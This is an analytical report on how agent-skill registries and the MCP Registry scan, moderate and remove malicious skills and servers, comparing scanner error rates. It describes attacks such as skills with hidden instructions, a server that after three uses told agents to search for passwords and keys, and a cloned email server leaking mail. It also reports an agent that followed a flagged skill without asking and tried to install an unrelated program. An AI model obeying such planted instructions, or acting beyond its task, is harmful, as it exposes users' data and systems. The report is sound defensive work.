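Scanners check every release on ClawHub, and a severe finding can hide a listing before anyone at the registry looks at it. skills.sh, Vercel's directory of skills, depends on scanners even more, because it requires no publisher login and so has no accounts to warn or ban. A skill joins the directory when somebody installs it from GitHub with the skills.sh program and the program reports the installation (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, *Context Matters*, 2026).

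### Three verdicts on skills.sh

skills.sh doesn't store the skills it lists. Its program fetches them from GitHub, whereas ClawHub distributes its own copies. The files a user receives through skills.sh can therefore differ from the ones a scanner checked, or even come from a different owner. Holzbauer and colleagues found 77 listed skills in five repositories whose addresses a stranger could have taken over. They reserved the account names themselves to keep attackers out, and told the platform.

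Three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, audit the skills, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*. Their results appear on each skill's page and again before installation. A skill flagged as malicious disappears from search results and the leaderboard, but anyone with a direct link can still open its page, which shows a warning.

The companies often disagree. In March 2026, Gen failed 13.76% of the skills it had scanned, Snyk 7.69% and Socket 3.79%. Holzbauer and colleagues added two scanners of their own and compared all five on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%), but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one scanner, and just 33 by all five. A registry would hide almost a third of these skills if it acted on any flag, but about one in 800 if it required flags from all five scanners.

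Each audit has its own page with a date and reasons. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *agentskills-io* (2026), dated 21 February, failed a skill for downloading and running a checking tool from a GitHub repository that Gen had not approved, even though the repository belongs to the Agent Skills standard itself. A month later, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *socket-scan* (2026) passed a skill from Socket that also downloads and runs outside code. Both verdicts may be defensible, since Socket's skill uses packages from npm, but they show how much a verdict can depend on a company's own list of trusted sources.

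### Rules, models and agents

ClawHub has changed its scanners at least twice in 2026. In March it used VirusTotal and its own language-model check. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June ClawHub had added NVIDIA's SkillSpector, and that the model check covered five questions, such as whether a skill requests more access than its purpose requires. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed test of such scanners, lists SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and ClawHub's own rule engine, which represent the three main designs.

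A rule-based scanner searches a skill's files for patterns specified by the scanner's developers, such as code that reads passwords and then contacts the internet. ClawHub's rule engine takes about 0.05 seconds per skill and always produces the same result for the same files. It can't recognise an attack that no rule describes, which is a serious weakness when the attack is a sentence in ordinary English.

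Model-assisted scanners check a skill with both rules and a language model, and how they combine the two affects their mistakes. Cisco's skill-scanner puts the skill's contents into a single prompt, and the model can add findings or make them more serious but can't remove any that the rules produced. Adding the model can therefore increase the number of harmless skills flagged but can't reduce it. SkillSpector runs three specialised model checks on each file, then a model review that discards findings it can't confirm, so its false alarms can decrease as well as increase.

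In an agent-based scanner, the model decides which files in the skill's folder to open and search. AI-Infra-Guard gathers background on the skill, compares the description with the code, and then reviews its own findings. It starts from a score of 100 and subtracts points for each problem that remains after the review. Another scanner, skill-vetter, is itself an agent skill. A coding agent follows its written procedure to check for warning signs and judge whether the permissions fit the skill's purpose.

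### A test of six scanners

Yang and colleagues tested these five scanners and skillscan-security, a rule-based scanner that no registry uses. They chose scanners with public code so that they could trace the causes of the scanners' mistakes. This ruled out the three on skills.sh, which run only on their makers' servers.

Their 1,477 test skills came from seven collections. Two came from real registries, and researchers wrote the other five for testing. The paper's abstract gives the total as 1,147, which must be an error, because the collections add up to 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, and the result counts also come to 1,477.

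Before the test, Yang and colleagues labelled each skill from a real registry by asking whether its publisher meant to harm the user and whether it could do harm. Of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had earlier confirmed as malicious, they agreed that only 95 were, reclassified 34 as harmless, and left out the other 28 as either unclear or risky but well meant. On this stricter count, malware made up about 0.10% of the 98,380 skills in the earlier study, not 0.16%. Careful reviewers can evidently disagree about the same skill, so a scanner's error rate can be no more exact than the labels used to calculate it.

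The table shows each scanner with the language model that gave it the best F1, a score that combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Scanner | Method | Registries using it | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's rule engine | Rules | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | None | 14.9% | 50.4% |
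| skill-scanner | Rules only | skillmd.com | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | skillmd.com | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector | Rules only | ClawHub, skillmd.com | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | ClawHub, skillmd.com | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent with GPT-5.4 | ClawHub | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Agent with Qwen3.6 | None | 7.0% | 6.3% |

With rules alone, skill-scanner missed nearly two-thirds of the malicious skills. Adding a language model, Qwen3.6, cut that to 4.9% and gave skill-scanner the best F1 of any scanner that a registry uses. skill-vetter missed slightly more malware but flagged far fewer harmless skills, so it did better overall.

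Skill-vetter is also cheap to run. With Qwen3.6, a small open model, it would cost about a tenth of a cent per skill at market prices for computing, or about $76 for the 65,175 listings ClawHub had in June. AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 was less accurate and costs 55 cents per skill, or about $36,000 for the same listings.

However, skill-vetter's 7.0% may not hold for other kinds of attacks. Yang and colleagues later tested skill-vetter with the same model on another collection, SkillSafetyBench, and it missed an average of 109 of the 154 malicious skills, or 71%. Five of the seven original collections were artificial, and scanners generally did better on these than on skills from real registries.

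Verdicts on an unchanged skill can also vary between runs, because language models choose their words partly at random. Across three runs on the skills from Liu, Chen and colleagues' collection, AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts on 64.3% and SkillSpector on 57.4%. Much of this inconsistency did not show in the overall scores, because mistakes in one run partly offset mistakes in another. A publisher whose skill passes one day and fails the next has good reason to doubt the process, and an attacker could keep resubmitting a skill until it passes.

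In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) also examined the results that ClawHub's scanners gave for skills on the registry itself. They collected 78 skills they considered malicious and 22 harmless ones. ClawHub's own scanner missed 49 of the 78 (63%), and VirusTotal missed 63 (81%). The study's definition of malicious is broad, though. One example is a skill that saves users' input to the agent's memory without checking it, which makes it vulnerable but not necessarily malicious. A scanner built to find malware would do badly on such cases even if it worked as intended.

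### Why scanners get skills wrong

Yang and colleagues also examined 2,790 findings from the scanners' false alarms. Of these, 36% concerned access to passwords, settings or local files. A scanner blocked clawcall, a harmless skill that makes phone calls for its user, because it sent a key to the company that had issued the key, which is how such services normally recognise a customer. Another 10% came from text that sounded like an attempt to control the agent. In one skill, an instruction not to ask permission before "phase 3" only told the agent to continue with the user's task.

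Some alarms reflected the scanners' limits. skill-scanner treats incomplete inspection as a serious problem, so it can block a skill merely because it couldn't read enough of it. SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 flagged a trading skill for lacking a risk warning. A registry may well want such warnings, but their absence doesn't make a skill malware.

The rule-based scanners mostly missed malware because they didn't detect the attack. The scanners that used a model often detected it but still let the skill through, which accounted for between 64.3% and 90.4% of their misses, depending on the scanner. In 92 of its 177 misses across the three models, skill-vetter detected the harmful instructions but passed the skill because the folder contained no program code to carry them out. Such instructions are still dangerous when the agent or its owner can carry them out, as ClawHavoc's fake installation steps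 had already shown.

AI-Infra-Guard dismissed 120 findings as outside its scope. For example, it classified a skill's instructions to bias the agent's valuations of companies as a compliance matter. Whether this was a mistake depends on the registry's own rules, as with the hidden commissions on ClawHub.

Better instructions can correct many of these mistakes. Yang and colleagues told skill-vetter to consider whether a suspicious action served the skill's purpose, and to look again before dismissing a real threat. In a test with GPT-5.4 on 150 harmless and 150 malicious skills, false alarms fell from an average of 66 to 9, and misses from 11 to 6. But with Qwen3.6, skill-vetter missed slightly more of SkillSafetyBench's malicious skills under the new instructions than before.

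### How many alarms are true

In the six-scanner test, 60% of the skills were malicious. In a large registry the share is usually well below 1%, so harmless skills produce most of the alarms even if a scanner rarely flags any one of them. If p is the share of skills that are malicious, c the share of malicious skills the scanner catches and f the share of harmless skills it flags, then:

share of alarms that are true = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

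Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 100 (1%) are malicious, and a person needs ten minutes to check each scanner alarm. The table applies the error rates of skill-scanner and skill-vetter, both with Qwen3.6, to this registry.

| | skill-scanner | skill-vetter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills caught, out of 100 | 95 | 93 |
| Harmless skills flagged, out of 9,900 | About 1,760 | About 620 |
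| Share of alarms that are true | 5% | 13% |
| Time to check every alarm | 310 hours | 120 hours |
| Share of true alarms if only 0.2% of skills are malicious | 1% | 3% |

skill-scanner catches two more malicious skills, but at the cost of about 190 extra hours of review. For half of skill-vetter's alarms to be true, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of harmless skills. On the other hand, a pass is worth something. A skill that passes skill-vetter has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 100 before the scan, provided that attackers haven't designed their skills to get past it.

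The real workload is probably heavier, because Yang and colleagues excluded skills that were risky or hard to classify, and a registry can't exclude them. They also collected ClawHub's published audit reports. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the 84,560 skills with usable results, or about 38,700. Even if 1% of those 84,560 skills were malicious and SkillSpector had flagged every one, only about 2% of its warnings would have concerned malware.

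ClawHub's rule engine, by contrast, caught only 7.4% of the malicious skills but raised no false alarms, which makes it better suited to triggering automatic penalties. It appears to be the scanner that could put a publisher on hold in May without a person's approval. But the test included only 591 harmless skills, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.5%. On a registry of ClawHub's size, that could affect more than 300 honest listings, so publishers still need a quick way to appeal an automatic hold.

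Cao and colleagues found that VirusTotal and SkillSpector both flagged 19.6% of ClawHub's software-engineering skills in June, while VirusTotal alone flagged another 11.4% and SkillSpector alone 17.3%. The alarms that only VirusTotal raised mostly concerned risky code, while those that only SkillSpector raised more often concerned instructions or permissions that were too broad. Acting only on skills that both scanners flag would reduce the number of alarms, but it would also discard warnings about problems that only one of them is designed to find.

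### Checking a skill against its project

A command that deletes files looks alarming in a skill on its own, but less so if the skill belongs to a well-documented disk-cleaning program. Holzbauer and colleagues used this kind of context to reassess skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 check had flagged. They randomly sampled 3,000 skills with their GitHub repositories and could copy the repository for 2,887 of them.

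A language model then compared each skill with the project's introduction and up to three of its other files, and judged whether the skill suited the project and whether the project looked malicious. The researchers combined these judgments with information such as the project's age and popularity. About 72% of the skills at least moderately matched their project's subject. Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

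This would save reviewers a lot of time, but it doesn't prove that the other 2,872 skills were safe. Two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless. With a sample that small, as many as 15% of the flagged cases could still have been malicious. An attacker can also supply a convincing context by copying an entire real project, as with the Paperclip skills on skills.sh.

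The method is best used to decide which skills people should review first. It cost about one cent per skill, so running it on all 86,800 skills that skills.sh listed in March would have cost about $840. It would help less on ClawHub, where skills don't come with a GitHub project for comparison.

### Approval that goes out of date

Hoppe (2026) emphasises in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that a scanner examines a skill at a different time from when the agent follows it. In June 2026, a test skill by the security firm AIR passed every scanner the firm tried, and only afterwards did AIR change the outside content the skill relied on, according to The Hacker News (2026). In November, a skill from a real malware campaign was still on skills.sh with passes from all three auditing companies, Zahn reported in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*.

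AIR sells security products and was launching its own skill marketplace at the time of the test, so it had an interest in showing that other companies' checks were inadequate. Nobody has independently confirmed its figures for how many users the test reached. But even if those figures are wrong, an approval is evidence only about the files a scanner saw on a particular date, not about later changes.

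A registry can make this clear by attaching each verdict to an exact version and withdrawing it when the files change. ClawHub could do this easily because it stores every version. skills.sh would need to record which version each company examined and have its program install that one. Neither registry can freeze a website that a skill depends on, so a skill that takes instructions from outside needs either repeated checks or a label marking those instructions as unscanned.

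### When warnings become routine

A user who followed SkillSpector's advice would avoid nearly half of ClawHub, and most of the skills they avoided would be harmless. After a few unnecessary warnings, they might reasonably start ignoring all of them, including the rare correct ones. These studies counted alarms, not users' reactions, so they can't show how often this happens, but PyPI's administrators gave up a scanner for much the same reason.

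*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a small company's scan of 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files with SkillSpector, using rules only. The scan produced 276 findings rated high or critical, none of them malicious. Seven pointed to real problems, such as an old skill that read a password file directly, and the other 269 were false alarms. Some of the false alarms came from the company's own security tools, which contained the patterns they were meant to block.

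The company kept the scanner but set its nightly scan to report only findings that nobody had reviewed yet. When the company planted ten malicious skills as a test, the scanner blocked nine. A registry could similarly record that a reviewer has accepted a finding and repeat the alarm only if the relevant files change. Without this record, every user who considers a popular skill has to judge the same false alarm.

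Agents add a different problem because they may never see the warning. In a sealed environment, Hossain and colleagues installed a skill presented as an update tool, which both VirusTotal and ClawHub's scanner had marked as suspicious. They asked the agent for a routine version check. Without asking for confirmation, the agent followed the skill for about half an hour and tried to install an unrelated trading program. The installation failed only because the agent lacked administrator rights. The scanners had been right, but the agent never received their warnings. A registry's installer could require the owner's approval for any flagged skill, but scanners now raise so many false alarms that owners would soon approve these requests out of habit.

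### Who watches the scanners?

The companies that scan skills answer mainly to the registry that chose them, whereas Valencia's guards answered to the farmers. Vercel calls Gen, Socket and Snyk its partners and describes their reports as independent, but its announcement sets no accuracy standard and gives publishers no way to contest a verdict.

The auditing companies also have their own interests. Each sells security products, and skills.sh displays its name just when users are thinking about risk. A missed attack can embarrass a scanner's maker, while a false alarm mostly harms the publisher, so the maker has a reason to flag too much. That probably isn't the only pressure, since failure rates on skills.sh are low. At ClawHub, Tencent develops one of the scanners and supplies maintainers for the registry, so some of the people best placed to criticise that scanner work for its developer.

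Public code makes outside supervision much easier. Yang and colleagues rebuilt ClawHub's rule engine from its published code and exactly reproduced its reports on six skills. On skills.sh, outsiders can compare the published verdicts, as Holzbauer and colleagues did, but they can't look inside the scanners to see why the verdicts differ. University researchers also have no duty to repeat their tests when a company changes its scanner or the model behind it.

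Registries could take on that duty themselves by regularly testing every scanner on a hidden set of known malware and a random sample of ordinary skills, then publishing how many malicious skills it missed and how many ordinary ones it wrongly flagged. People who don't work for the scanners' makers would have to choose and label the skills, and users and publishers could elect some members of this group. Publishers could appeal verdicts to the same group. Computing costs are no obstacle, since running all 1,477 of Yang and colleagues' test skills through AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4, the most expensive combination, would cost about $820. Labelling would take much more effort and would need to continue as attackers changed their methods.

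## The official MCP Registry: light moderation at the centre, curation by others

ClawHub and skills.sh arrange for scanners to check what they list, but the official MCP Registry, a public catalogue of MCP servers, leaves scanning to other registries. The Model Context Protocol project launched it in September 2025 as a "source of truth" that other catalogues could copy and build on. Its backers include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, which runs its own catalogue.

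According to SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries*, finding a server was tedious before the launch, and each program that used MCP servers installed them in its own way. A central registry lets a publisher enter a server's details once. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* divides the remaining work as follows.

| Layer | Examples | What it stores | What the designers expect it to check |
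|---|---|---|---|
| Package registries | npm, PyPI, Docker Hub | The server's code | Malware and vulnerabilities |
| Official MCP Registry | There is only one | Names, descriptions and installation instructions | That the publisher controls the name and the package |
| Subregistries | GitHub's MCP Registry, PulseMCP, companies' private catalogues | Copies of entries, with additions such as ratings | Quality and security, to whatever standard each one sets |

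The designers intend the programs that run agents to read from a subregistry, where somebody may have selected and checked the entries. They don't intend agents or these programs to use the official registry directly.

### One entry from publisher to user

SafeDep, a security company, traced the MCP Registry entry for its own server, vet-mcp, which helps agents avoid malicious packages. SafeDep published version 1.12.16 in the registry on 10 December 2025. GitHub's container registry stores the code as a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run.

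To list a server like this, a publisher first adds a label with the server's name to the image, then logs in and submits the entry, as GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* explains. SafeDep's entry contains the name io.github.safedep/vet-mcp, a one-line description, the image's address and the settings needed to start it. A subregistry that copies the entry can add a rating or scan result in a separate part of the record. GitHub's subregistry is more selective, and publishers have to e-mail GitHub to request a listing.

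When a user chooses vet-mcp, their agent program combines the image's address and the settings into one command. The command downloads the image from GitHub's container registry and starts it on the user's computer, so the code never passes through the MCP Registry.

Other entries have no package. They give the web address of a server running on the publisher's own machines, and the user's agent sends its requests there. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, read the whole registry in August 2026 and found that 26.9% of its version records named no package. These servers lack the bottom layer of the design because package registries have no code to scan. A subregistry can test how a remote server behaves, but it may be unable to see the code, which the publisher can change at any time.

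### What a namespace proves

Each server's name starts with a namespace, and the publisher must prove control of it. The Model Context Protocol project's authentication guide describes two main ways to do this. Someone who logs in as the GitHub user alice can publish under io.github.alice. The owner of example.com can publish under com.example after putting a public key in the domain's settings or in a file on its website and signing in with the matching private key.

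Only owners of a GitHub organisation can publish under its name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could overwrite the organisation's entries. Rules like these would have stopped unrelated accounts from using official prefixes for 23 plugins on ClawHub.

But control of a name does not show that the publisher is honest, and SafeDep warns that attackers can still register names that resemble well-known ones. In September 2025, researchers found what they described as the first malicious MCP server in real use. Its developer had copied a library that lets AI assistants send e-mail through the Postmark service and published the copy on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the version of 17 September contained the malicious code. Koi estimated that it was sending 3,000 to 15,000 of its users' e-mails to the developer's server every day.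 If the developer had listed it in the MCP Registry under his own GitHub name, his proof of ownership would have been genuine.

A publisher can also lose a domain after proving ownership of it. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OX Security examined 15,465 public MCP servers and found some on expired domains. Whoever buys an expired domain can pass the MCP Registry's check as its new owner, and may also receive requests from agents that still use the old address.

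In May 2026, a researcher disclosed a flaw in the registry's other ownership check, which covers packages. For a container image, the registry looks for a label with the server's name. If the image's host refused to answer because it had received too many requests, the registry skipped the check and accepted the entry. According to GitHub's advisory, *MCP Registry* (2026), an attacker could deliberately trigger this and list somebody else's well-known image as their own. The developers had chosen to skip the check so that heavy traffic would not delay publishers, although the registry refused any npm or PyPI entry it couldn't verify.

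The reporter rated the flaw as medium severity, but the maintainers settled on low because an attacker could neither alter the image nor publish under anyone else's namespace. The reporter demonstrated the problem on a local copy rather than the live registry, and the maintainers fixed it in version 1.7.9. The low rating seems reasonable for the direct harm, but subregistries need to be able to rely on the ownership check because it is one of the few that the central registry performs itself.

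### What the maintainers remove and what they keep

Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove malware, illegal content, servers that don't work and spam, which includes listing one server repeatedly under different names. The malware rule applies whatever the publisher's intentions, and the registry's 2025 terms of use forbid malware even for research. Security companies therefore aren't allowed to run experiments there like those in which they placed test skills in skill registries.

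The maintainers deliberately allow low-quality servers, servers that do the same thing as others, adult content and servers with security vulnerabilities in the registry. Kraishan's results help explain why removing every vulnerable server would be difficult. A scanner flagged serious weaknesses in 1,599 (11.1%) of the 14,353 servers whose source code Kraishan could obtain. After checking a sample of the findings by hand, Kraishan estimated that the true share was about 7.6%, so removing every flagged server would have removed about 500 by mistake.

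Most of the real weaknesses were careless settings, such as accepting connections from anyone without a password. As with vulnerable skills, publishers can fix these, but users need to know about them in the meantime. The policy doesn't require a warning. A subregistry can add one to its own copy, so whether users see one depends on which subregistry they use.

When the maintainers remove a server, they change its status to "deleted" and leave the record readable so that subregistries can see what happened. They may erase the record in extreme cases, for example if the text itself is illegal. A publisher who disagrees can open a GitHub issue explaining why the server doesn't meet the criteria for removal. This makes appeals public, unlike ClawHub's online form. However, the project that removed the server also hears the appeal, and the policy sets no deadline for an answer.

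The policy also warns that its rules may not be enforced, and advises anyone using the data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". This warning is justified. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) tried to run randomly chosen servers and had to exclude some, most often because the server never started. This was nearly three times as common as exclusion because a server required credentials. Some of the servers that failed to start may have needed a different set-up, but the maintainers evidently don't test for broken servers systematically.

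### The claim of 64.7 million entries

SafeDep reported that the registry had about 64.7 million server entries for 1,691 distinct packages. SafeDep thought publishers' automated systems were submitting the same version of the same server many times. Its article is undated, but it includes an example from December 2025, so the count can't be much older than that.

The registry's own data contradict SafeDep's larger total. Kraishan found 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records, which filled 727 pages of up to 100 records each. SafeDep's total would have filled about 647,000 pages. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) separately reports 3,510 active servers on 30 April 2026 and 18,966 on 28 July. SafeDep's explanation also conflicts with Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which requires a unique version number for every update.

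The project may have deleted many entries after SafeDep counted them. However, the records Kraishan collected went back to September 2025, so there had been no complete reset. A counting error, such as reading the same pages repeatedly, seems more likely. A count of 1,691 packages is plausible for a registry that still had only 3,510 active servers in April.

SafeDep was right that automated publishing creates clutter, and one server had 1,159 versions. But servers averaged only about 3.4 versions each, so a subregistry can easily copy the whole catalogue. Reviewing it is harder. The registry gained about 174 servers a day between Bharti's two counts. At the ten minutes per listing used earlier for ClawHub, reviewing each day's additions would take 29 hours.

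### Who is responsible for a malicious server?

The MCP Registry's layers resemble Ostrom's nested enterprises, but nobody has a clear duty to check a particular server, whereas farmers on Valencia's canals knew whose guards patrolled each channel. The central registry leaves scanning to the package registries below it and the subregistries above it. Under its terms, it accepts no responsibility for any listed server, and users must evaluate each one themselves. Package registries scan for malware but miss some of it, and they can't check remote servers. Subregistries may scan their entries but don't have to.

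OX Security examined 15,465 servers and found no vetting by marketplaces. Security companies have an interest in finding gaps, and some subregistries, such as GitHub's, do select their entries. Even so, the finding suggests that a server can pass through every layer without anyone inspecting it.

The maintainers knew about this risk. In a GitHub discussion, *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, an engineer from the team behind the NuGet package registry asked who would take down a malicious server and how quickly, and suggested that the central registry and those copying it would share responsibility for keeping the ecosystem clean. A maintainer replied that the main responsibility fell to npm, PyPI and the other hosts, since the MCP Registry stores no code. The maintainer called this view "perhaps naive" and acknowledged that the project had no long-term staff for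 this work.

The maintainer's answer makes sense for malicious packages, because npm can stop everyone from downloading one, whichever subregistry they used. Only the publisher or the hosting company can shut down a remote server, but the MCP Registry can hide its entry from new users, so the Registry's response matters much more for remote servers than for packages. A clearer rule would make the central maintainers primarily responsible for acting on reports about remote servers, and the package registries primarily responsible for acting on reports about packages.

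### How a removal reaches users

A user who finds a malicious server should report it to the package registry and also open an issue with the MCP Registry. If the maintainers agree, several people still have to handle the removal.

| Step | Who must act | How long it may take |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the entry as deleted | The central maintainers | No stated limit |
| Copy the new status | Each subregistry | Up to an hour if it follows the project's advice, or four hours in Bharti's system |
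| Stop listing the server | Each subregistry | Its own decision |
| Remove installed copies | The user or their employer | Until they learn of the problem |

Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* recommends that subregistries keep each server's status up to date, but says only that they "may prefer" to remove deleted servers. A subregistry could therefore follow the guidance and still offer a server that the maintainers had deleted as malware. The project could fix this by giving the reason for each deletion and requiring any subregistry that uses the official data to stop offering malware within a set time.

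Copies also make removal harder during an outage. The designers consider up to 24 hours of downtime acceptable because subregistries can keep working from their stored entries. Users therefore keep access to good servers, but also to a bad one if the maintainers can't send out its removal.

Even a perfect system of copying would update only the catalogue, not the servers people have already installed. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reported that the developer of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm immediately after Koi contacted him, but organisations already using it remained exposed. They had to remove the program themselves and replace any passwords it might have seen. An agent program could warn its user by regularly checking the status of installed servers. Companies could do the same for all their staff through a private subregistry if they also recorded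 who had installed what.

### Changes after approval

An installed server can also change without anyone removing or reinstalling it. Kraishan found that 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the protocol doesn't notify installed programs when a server moves, and neither the registry nor the user can easily tell a routine move from a takeover.

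None of the registry's 72,606 version records contained the information that matters most to an agent, which is the definitions that tell it what each of a server's tools does and how to use it. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a malicious server that Pillar Security found in August 2026. The server offered harmless text formatting until an agent had used its tools three times, then changed its instructions and directed the agent to look for passwords and keys. The attackers were spreading it through proposed code changes on GitHub, but a registry entry would not have revealed the change in instructions either.

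Users can pin a local server, which means requesting one exact version of it, but this doesn't necessarily fix the versions of the other packages the server depends on. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in tests by the security company Corelight, pinned servers still downloaded new versions of these packages without telling the user.

Subregistries that check servers therefore have to repeat their checks. Bharti tested whether they could save effort by focusing on the entries that had changed most often. Rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions later changed, because few servers had any history of changes. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its text changes, along with regular sweeps of the whole catalogue. Descriptions changed about 39 times a day in July, which a subregistry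 could manage. But these descriptions have at most 100 characters, so an unchanged description is weak evidence that the server still behaves as it did.

Kraishan recommends recording tool definitions with each version and asking users to consent again when a remote server moves to a new host. Both measures would help subregistries and users notice changes. A malicious remote server could still show one set of tools to the registry and another to its users, so the user's agent program would also need to compare the tools it receives with the recorded definitions.

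### The case for an open centre

The designers wanted a registry that a small group could run without favouring any company. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Design Principles* rules out ranking servers or judging their quality, and advises against features that need constant human moderation. This limit is sensible because the registry's backers compete with one another. If the registry ranked Microsoft's servers above a rival's, the rival would have reason to doubt the ranking even if it was fair.

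Users also need different things. A bank may want only servers that its own staff have inspected, while a hobbyist may be happy to try an unfinished one. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* describes how an organisation can use a subregistry to control which servers its AI tools can reach, or to add internal ones. Under Model Context Protocol's *Ecosystem Vision*, public subregistries would also serve particular communities. In a talk summarised by Glama (2025), the designers encouraged developers of agent programs to combine the central data with their own additions.

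A curator's mistake also does less damage in this design. If one subregistry wrongly rejects a server, the server's publisher can still reach users through others, whereas a wrongful removal from a single dominant catalogue could cut the publisher off from nearly all users. Different curators may notice different problems, which is the kind of overlap that Dietz, Ostrom and Stern recommended for large systems.

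However, diverse curators help one another only if they share what they find. A subregistry adds scan results to its own copy of an entry, so other subregistries won't see them unless they check that copy or someone manually reports the problem to the centre. The design distributes entries well, but it also needs an automatic channel for confirmed malware. One subregistry's findings would then protect users of the others, and each could still make its own decisions about quality.

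Keeping the central registry open is therefore reasonable, but it depends on users having a good subregistry and knowing which one they are using. Some of the most influential curators also sell the agents, which gives them more resources to check servers and more control over which publishers succeed.

### The working group and its charter

The registry began in February 2025, when the protocol's creators asked PulseMCP and the team behind Goose, an open-source agent, to help build it. Its first announcement listed 16 contributors from at least nine companies. The Registry Working Group, which now runs it, has only four members, from PulseMCP, Stacklok, TeamSpark and Ravenmail, according to the Model Context Protocol project's charter of 8 April 2026. Former members from Anthropic and GitHub have emeritus status, though the charter still lists both as maintainers.

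The group's members meet for half an hour a week. They decide technical questions by consensus, while the two leads set priorities. The protocol's core maintainers, whose project is now part of the Agentic AI Foundation, must approve changes to the specification and any expansion of the group's scope. These rules are clearer than the arrangement at RubyGems, but the charter has no procedure of its own for removing a member, and removal was what people at RubyGems fought over.

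Publishers and users can report problems, join public discussions and propose changes, but they don't elect the group's members. Existing members sponsor new ones. By Ostrom's standard, this is only limited collective choice. However, subregistries can write their own rules without needing the centre's approval, which ClawHub's publishers can't do.

The charter makes the group responsible for moderation tools and community reporting, but its measures of success cover uptime, technical standards, the number of popular servers listed and use by subregistries. None covers how quickly the group removes malware or how many subregistries act on a removal. With four members and a short weekly meeting, the group is likely to prioritise the goals it has agreed to measure.

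The registry is still in preview. The Model Context Protocol project froze the registry's API in October 2025 so that others could build on it, but the charter gives no date for general availability. At the end of November 2026, nearly 15 months after the launch, the documentation still warned of breaking changes and possible data resets.

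## Company-run marketplaces and who answers for what they list

The designers of the MCP Registry expected other organisations to decide which servers were worth using. Anthropic does this for users of its Claude models through a directory of plugins and MCP servers, which it calls connectors. Publishers and users have no vote, and Anthropic's terms allow the company to refuse or remove a listing at any time and for any reason, and to change the terms without notice.

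### How a server gets into Anthropic's directory

Suppose a software company wants to list a server that lets Claude read and edit customer records. Anyone with a paid Claude plan can submit a server, so a new account costs slightly more than one on ClawHub. Anthropic's portal connects to the server and copies its list of tools. The company adds a privacy policy, documentation, a support contact, and its own name and website. It also confirms that it has tried every tool, and it accepts seven policy statements on matters such as moving money and collecting conversations.

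Anthropic then scans the submission automatically and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label. People review only some submissions. An automated assessment also selects servers that seem highly useful, and these get a slower "Verified" review in which reviewers run each tool. This puts the most effort into servers that many people will probably use, but an obscure server that can delete files may never get the same test.

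Many of the rules concern what Claude may do without asking the user. Anthropic rejects any tool that can both read and change data, and requires publishers to mark each tool as read-only or destructive. Claude can run read-only tools without asking each time, but it always asks before running a destructive one. If a publisher marked a tool that deletes data as read-only, Claude could run it without giving the user a chance to refuse. A reviewer who ran the tool would probably notice, but reviewers may not have run the tools in a Community listing.

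Anthropic's directory policy also settles some questions that ClawHub left open. It bans paid promotion, software that moves money, hidden instructions, and telling Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere. The ClawHub skill that steered users to brokers through referral links would almost certainly have broken the ban on paid promotion. Developers must also own or control the services their software connects to, which gives Anthropic grounds to refuse a copy like postmark-mcp.

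In its policy, Anthropic promises ongoing reviews, but under the terms it has no duty to monitor anything it lists. The earlier terms already allowed security testing and removal for any reason but did not include this disclaimer. Anthropic can therefore test a server whenever it likes but does not owe any particular user a test. The lack of a duty to monitor matters most for remote servers, because their owners can change the code after approval.

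A publisher can read reviewers' comments in the portal and e-mail the review team. The terms provide no independent appeal and no compensation for a removal. The rules can also change after publishers join. In April 2026, Anthropic promised a single review process and no preferred connectors. By November it had introduced the Verified label, and some features, such as a separate server address for each customer, were available only to Verified listings. There may be good security reasons for this, but the publishers had no say in it.

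### AutoScout24's internal marketplace

A marketplace inside one company is easier to govern because the company knows all its publishers. AutoScout24, an online car market with more than 170 engineers, keeps its shared plugins in one code repository. Bermühler (2026), in *Designing a Coding Agent Skills Marketplace for Your Organisation*, explains that engineers started it informally and the security and platform teams added rules after it became popular.

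A team that wants to add a plugin follows five steps:

1. It asks the platform team whether the plugin would be useful across the company.
2. It creates the plugin's folder in the required structure.
3. It adds the plugin to the marketplace's central list.
4. It names itself as the owner in a file that GitHub uses to assign reviewers.
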